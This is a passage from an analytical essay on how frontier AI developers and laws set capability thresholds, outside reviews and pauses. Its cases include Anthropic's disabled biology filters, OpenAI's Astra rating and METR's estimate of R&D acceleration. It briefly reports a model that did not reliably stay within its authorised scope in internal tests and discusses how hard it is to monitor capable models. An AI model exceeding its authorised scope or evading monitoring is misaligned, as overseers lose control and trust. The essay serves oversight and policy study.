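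Anthropic's own requirement was much narrower at first. Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. A model counted as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had become twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, for reasons that plausibly included the automation of research.

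METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic suggests that the second test may already be close. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's definition covers overall capability, so it doesn't settle whether the test has been met. But it does show why someone other than Anthropic should decide.

In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This is an improvement because management can no longer avoid a review by declaring its models insufficiently capable. The Trust still has to recognize when a review is needed and request one. Anthropic must now brief the Trust regularly, but management prepares the briefings.

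Outside reviews can also come too late. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic releases a model about every two months, so it could release three between full reports six months apart. Anthropic partly addresses this by updating its assessment when it releases a model that makes the last one out of date, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model does. An outside reader who waits for the next full report would still be studying decisions the company made months earlier.

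Evaluators who work inside the company could notice problems sooner. In September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a permanent team of outsiders roughly the access an employee has. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the team would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic agreed to an assessment by METR in October, The Straits Times reports, and OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations in November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, recommends similar steps.

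Outside evaluators have apparently had less access than employees. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes this to companies wanting to protect their intellectual property and to the expense and nuisance of providing access. A company has good reasons to hide its training methods from people who may later work for a competitor, but an evaluator who can't see those methods can't say much about whether they reward deception.

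Developers and researchers have proposed several events that should start an outside review:

| What starts the review | Who proposes or uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy redaction of a report on a highly capable model | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Leaves out every model below a very high level |
| A request by an independent body | Anthropic, version 3.2 | The body may not know when to ask |
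| A major event, or a change that invalidates an earlier finding | Brundage and colleagues | Someone has to notice and report the change |
| The start of training or internal use of a new frontier model | Amodei, for the company's own assessments, which Mowshowitz wants independently audited | Misses gains in models already in use |

Evaluators inside the company would help with most of these weaknesses, because they could see a change without waiting for the company to report it. They would still need the power to act on what they saw. At present, they can advise the company and, where their agreement allows it, tell the public.

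### What the law adds

Legislators have begun to make parts of the companies' frameworks legally binding. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all draw on these frameworks, according to GovAI. Coverage under all three starts with training compute, which officials can define in one line.

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
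| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, which creates a presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties for companies that have over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models at release, and report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
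| New York RAISE Act | Similar limits on compute and revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

A developer can challenge the European presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it used less. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, so the Act is the only one of the three with something like a gate. Developers can sign the Code of Practice, which lets them choose their own trigger points for light tests, as one way to show compliance.

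California counts the compute used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining, so a developer can't stay under the limit by shifting compute to post-training. The state also requires a report on each new or substantially modified model, which is a version-based trigger. The largest developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

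However, compute determines only which developers and models the laws cover. California requires a large developer to describe the capability thresholds it uses, but the developer chooses those thresholds and decides what to do when a model reaches one. It may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore permits a rewrite like Anthropic's in February, which the company explained.

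Anthropic also wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the statutes, while its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Mowshowitz sees this as evidence that a company can write one document for the law and another "for real". One practical argument for the separation is that a company that faced a fine for every ambitious promise would make fewer of them. But the separation also makes the policy, which describes Anthropic's intentions in the most detail, harder for California to enforce than the framework.

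The maximum fine is much larger in Europe than in California. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe $1.5 billion in Europe, but California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, which the company takes in every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit by the state would hurt a company of that size mainly through bad publicity and any internal documents it made public. A six-week delay would cost the company far more than California's fine, so the fine alone would not persuade it to wait.

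### Amodei's five principles

On November 30, 2026, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders each proposed stronger rules, within hours of each other. Amodei addressed his proposal to legislators and limited it to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarise his five principles:

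- A company must assess the risks when it begins to train a new frontier model and when its staff begin to use it, as well as at release. It must also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or third parties that they license, must test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The authorities can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
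- Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, in an arrangement like the supervision of banks.
- A company must wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The authorities can block the training or deployment of a model that reaches certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Together, the second and fifth principles would create a gate that the developer does not control. Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the regulations. This liability matters because it would apply to dangers that no threshold covers. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan itself, but it presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

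Amodei leaves the threshold values to a qualified agency. He also doesn't define how much safety a given increase in capability would require, which is the hardest part. An agency that demanded too little would approve everything, and one that demanded proof of safety might stop the industry, since nobody can yet provide such proof.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still supports giving governments the power to block models, because companies are worse placed to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. To slow progress, he would rather cap the computation that companies spend on AI research. An inspector can check a cap by measuring chip use, without deciding whether a safety case is convincing. But a cap slows harmless research as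 much as dangerous research. It would work best as a temporary limit while an agency learns to judge safety cases.

Mowshowitz supports the principles too, but doubts that a legislator could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. He asks who would audit the reports and what would happen to a company that failed. Amodei's proposed power to block models answers the second question in principle. The agency would need people who could find the flaw in a report written by the company's experts, and such people are expensive to hire.

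Some politicians consider the whole approach too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). As with a set of thresholds, somebody would have to determine when a model had become that powerful.

### OpenAI's agreed limits

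In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) may become relative to people. Developers would share these limits and could relax them as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if they could no longer understand it.

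They would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. At the first threshold, the evidence would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, because OpenAI has found monitoring harder as its models improve. This focus is more specific than Amodei's "matching improvements", and a developer can at least test monitoring by checking how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour.

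Almost everything else is undecided. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Altman calls the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

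| Question | Amodei | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds? | A qualified agency | Shared standards, though society should decide how far AI may exceed people |
| What do they measure? | Dangerous capabilities, with no values given | Perplexity and other evaluations, with no values given |
| What must the developer show? | Safety and security that match the model's capability | Adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to monitor the model |
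| Who checks? | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Undefined |
| What happens if the developer falls short? | The authorities can block training, internal use or release | Undefined |

The proposals could fit together, with an agency enforcing limits that developers had helped to define. OpenAI's proposal would be hard to carry out without a government. Competitors who agree to restrict their products may run into antitrust law, and Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and need government support. An agreement would also share the weakness of the competitor clauses. If one developer crossed the limit and nobody could penalise it, the others could follow for the same reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause.

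## What happened when thresholds were reached, missed or changed

Developers have been running their own gates since 2023, and several models have since reached a threshold or come close enough that the developer acted as if they had. Five questions help to judge how well a gate worked:

1. Did it fire? The developer has to recognise that the model has reached the threshold, or may have.
2. Was it in time? The finding has to come before the step that creates the danger.
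3. Did it change what the developer did?
4. Would the developer have done so anyway?
5. Could outsiders check?

A gate can do well on the first three and still achieve nothing if the company would have taken the same precautions without it. The table gives short answers for four threshold findings and for one release that OpenAI stopped for another reason.

| Case | Did the gate fire? | In time? | What changed? | Would the developer have done so anyway? | Could outsiders check? |
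|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, as a precaution | Before release | Stricter protections | Perhaps not, since Claude Sonnet 4 didn't get them | Partly, but a gap in the filters stayed hidden for over a year |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes, as a precaution | Before release | Stricter safeguards for biology | Unknown | Mostly from OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, as a precaution | Before release | Stricter safeguards for hacking | Unknown | Mostly from OpenAI's own account |
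| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Yes | Before release, but after internal use began | Paused work, wider monitoring, limited access | Some of it, because of the Hugging Face attack | Mostly from OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | No capability threshold involved | Before release | OpenAI shelved the release | Yes, it did | No |

### Claude Opus 4 and the missing filters

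Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day but applied its Level 3 protections only to Opus 4. The company had the same competitors, customers and reputation to consider with both models, so the difference is fairly good evidence that the policy mattered. It isn't proof, because Opus 4 was the more capable model and a careful company without a policy might also have protected it better.

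The protections include classifiers that block help with biological weapons. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that these classifiers had been off from May 2025, the month it activated Level 3, until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. A Russian news report, *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), gives the figures as about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. A setting intended only for employees had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the conversations never reached Anthropic's monitoring systems.

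Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations. It flagged 1,197 as suspicious, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams, and Anthropic found no clear case of malicious use. The contractors were vetted, so the danger was smaller than if the public product had lost its filters. But Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have other problems it didn't know about. It had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 Risk Report, which it published while the filters were still off.

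The review was therefore triggered before release and the developer acted on it, but part of the required safeguard was missing for eleven months. No outsider could have found this by reading the policy, the threshold decision or the February report.

### OpenAI's two High ratings

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. It trained the model to refuse more requests and added always-on monitors. A month earlier, OpenAI had warned that it expected its coming models to reach this level.

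GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released on February 5, 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution. According to CISO Marketplace (2026), Altman had announced on January 23 that the company would reach this level "soon". These warnings suggest that OpenAI was forecasting when it would reach its thresholds, as Karnofsky had hoped companies would. They also make the effect of the rating hard to see, because if the safeguards are ready by launch day, nothing visibly changes when OpenAI applies the rating.

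One of the safeguards OpenAI accepted for a High model was also much weaker than the version it built only months later. OpenAI reports that, in its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High, refused 59% of requests, while the later model, Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI also has filters outside the model, so the share of attacks that succeeded against the product with Sol may be lower than 41%.

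Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face. If so, the High rating had helped produce suitable safeguards, but the company wasn't using them where the accident happened.

### Astra and its shelved successor

The Critical finding on Astra is the strongest case, because OpenAI gathered evidence until it could give a definite answer and some of the consequences were burdensome. OpenAI said on August 7 that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

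But the Hugging Face attack had happened only a few weeks earlier and would have led any sensible company to tighten its security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes it possible to partly separate the effects of the attack and the threshold. OpenAI now requires its new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a rule that doesn't depend on the Critical finding. Once the company suspected that Astra was Critical, it extended the monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for all work involving the model. Those additions are probably the best measure of the threshold's own effect.

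OpenAI's reason for limiting who could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities is harder to establish. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) connects the limits with the Critical designation. Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue. That gives it a commercial reason to keep the tools it sells to defenders away from attackers, so it might have restricted access even without the designation. However, a small group of testers brings in less money than a general release.

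OpenAI later held back another model without any new capability finding. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests measured behaviour, but the Critical rating may still have played a part, since at that level OpenAI has to guard against a model's own unauthorised actions as well as misuse.

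The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch even when no capability threshold requires it. This reflects well on the company, but it weakens the case that the threshold alone caused Astra's delay.

### Late, missing and disputed reviews

In October 2024, after the first year of its policy, Anthropic published a list of its failures to comply. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers. The tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer the policy called for. Anthropic had also replaced a set of placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without revising the policy, although the policy's ambiguous text may have required a revision.

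Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case and said the three extra days had produced better tests. The delay was trivial, because even if capabilities double every four months, they grow by less than 2% in three days. Poor elicitation is more worrying, and Anthropic's response to the missed deadline also matters more than the delay. To avoid rushed tests, it extended the interval between reviews to six months, which gives capabilities twice as long to grow.

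Google and OpenAI drew criticism in spring 2025 for releasing models without safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a model card, a summary of the model and its tests, about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, its name for such a report, and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model.

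The companies may have done the reviews even though the reports were missing, but outsiders had only their word for it. In both cases, a label the company had chosen ("experimental", "not frontier") determined what it had to disclose. Triggers based on version numbers have the same weakness. Google's label is more troubling because people could use the experimental model straight away.

Outside reviews have also come late. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it generally represented its evidence clearly, but METR's review appeared on March 12, when customers were already using the model.

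Other disputes in 2026 concerned changes to the thresholds. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". According to the Russian report on the missing filters, the biological threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers and now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. If so, a model could have been above the threshold in April and below it in June without having changed. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the threshold definitions as a whole have gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. Detail can make a threshold easier to test, but it also gives a company more conditions it can say its model doesn't meet.

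In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic. He pointed out that the company had dropped its commitment to pause, and that its separate legal compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including supporting California's SB 53, filtering biology questions very aggressively and delaying its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these were substantial sacrifices. However, they don't answer Calvin's point about internal deployment, because a company can make good decisions and still leave itself free to make different ones later.

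### Anthropic's AI research threshold

The most important dispute was over whether AI had begun to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's threshold is reached when one year brings as much progress as two years did in the past. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development. Anthropic's policy has not required a pause since it was rewritten in February 2026.

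In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to how fast AI capabilities improve overall, and that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough to meet it. The two measures differ greatly. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because an experiment that takes an hour to write may still have to wait for a training run, and may fail.

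METR (2026) had already objected in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI might substantially speed up research well before it could do all of it.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) finds the company less sure of that rating this time, because its best tests had become too easy for its models. The public version stated that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version, which METR read. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought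 this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. That month it also published an R&D Automation Index, which is easy to confuse with the threshold but measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast the models improve as a result. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from 0, where AI is not involved, to 5, where AI works fully on its own. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it completes most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision.

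METR did try to measure that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests on 11 weeks with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews. The public part of the calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how steeply the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

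METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), this is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

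The interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to grade, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. METR judged overall, partly from non-public evidence, that the pace had about doubled, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

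Even an exact figure of 1.9 would leave room for argument about the threshold. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If only AI's share counts, the relevant figure is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

and the total would have to reach 2.25 before AI's share alone amounted to a doubling. The baseline matters too. Version 3.0 of the policy compared progress with the years from 2018 to 2024, while METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025. If progress was already faster in METR's baseline period, a speed-up of 1.9 over that period would be well above two by the policy's older standard.

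| Date (2026) | Source | What it measured | Finding on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's Risk Report | Pace of progress, with models up to July 15 | Not reached, though the private version called it plausible |
| September | Anthropic | Pace of progress | No sustained doubling |
| November 5 | METR | Pace on well-specified tasks, including unreleased models | About twice as fast; plausible that the July models had already crossed |
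| November 9 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | One released model | Not reached, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended prospectus | Expected future models and the overall pace | Reached |

Anthropic declared the threshold reached in a filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In an earlier amendment, the company had warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner points out that the filing is compatible with the previous day's system card, because the card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

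It is doubtful that the declaration came in time, although it was early in the sense that it rested on future models. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agree that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but find it plausible that those models had already crossed what they call an early warning threshold. Anthropic had written nearly the same thing in private in August. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had treated failing to rule out a threshold as enough to trigger the gate. By that standard, the gate should have been triggered in August, almost three months before it was. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training two more unreleased models in the meantime, one in August or September and one in September or October.

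It is also unclear what the declaration changed. Anthropic had disclosed a delay to its next pretraining run, which was put back six weeks, in its prospectus on October 26, two weeks before it declared the threshold reached. It may have acted because it saw the threshold coming. The 14-day wait before new models do AI research came after the declaration and is more likely to be a result of it, although The Straits Times links the wait to METR's findings only by mentioning both. The safety policy may not have been the main reason for the declaration, since a prospectus has to describe material risks whether or not a safety policy mentions them.

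Outsiders could check more than usual, though still not much. METR had no commercial stake in the answer and reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who serves as its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In his full statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too, and promises a report on where Anthropic stands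 against its policy.

His argument is somewhat convincing for the technical details, but it does much less to justify making the public August report sound more certain than the private one. Saying that the doubling might already have happened would have told competitors very little.

### Studies that grade the frameworks

Researchers have also tried to judge gates by reading the policies behind them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They give a score, quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion.

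Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for new science. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, and that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification.

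The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six areas and covers companies' practices beyond their frameworks. Two proposals from 2024 set out how to judge a framework but did not grade any. One has seven criteria and a grading scale from A to F, and the other has nine criteria.

The low scores are most useful for showing which commitments are missing. They don't mean that the companies are 18% safe, or that an airline's standards are right for a technology this new. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they warn that documents may not reflect what companies do.

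When Anthropic received the highest score of the twelve, its biological filters had been off on the contractors' platforms for about seven months, and nobody at the company had noticed. Less than three months later, it removed its commitment to pause. A grader working from the published policy could not have detected the missing filters or predicted that change. Such a grader might also underrate a company that tests its models carefully but writes very little about it.

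There are too few cases to test whether grades predict how companies behave when a review comes due. The table at the start of this section lists five, four from OpenAI and one from another company.

### The missing counterfactual

The effect of a threshold is the difference between what the developer did and what it would have done without one, and only the first can be observed. Medical researchers can estimate a treatment's effect by giving some patients a placebo, but nobody can release the same model both with and without a threshold.

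On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It released the model 27 days later, on September 3. OpenAI has not published the release date it had planned, so it is unclear whether the finding delayed the launch. The delay was two weeks if OpenAI had planned to launch on August 20, and there was none if it had always intended to launch in early September. Either way, the finding changed the security around the model.

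Motives don't settle the matter either, because a company that restricts a model may be following its policy, protecting its reputation, trying to avoid regulation or waiting for a product to be ready, and its staff may disagree about which reason decided it. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei concedes that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every costly decision on his list, and the same is true of every case in this section.

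The sample is also skewed, because outsiders mostly learn about the threshold decisions that companies choose to announce. When a developer quietly dismisses a worrying test result, there is no case to study, and the record looks better than it should. The record also leaves out some of the policy's successes, such as a developer deciding not to train a model because it would certainly fail the review. Nobody knows which omission is more common.

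Comparisons between models from the same company are the best substitute available. Comparing Opus 4 with Sonnet 4, and Astra with OpenAI's other models, suggests that thresholds changed the safeguards. These comparisons provide little evidence about whether a threshold would stop a company from releasing a valuable model at all, because the company released the model in all four threshold cases.

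Developers could make the comparison much easier by giving an outside auditor their planned launch date and safeguards before testing a model. The auditor would then compare these plans with what happened after the review. A developer might exaggerate its original plans to make the review look effective, so the auditor would also need to see the plans that the developer's sales and engineering teams were using.
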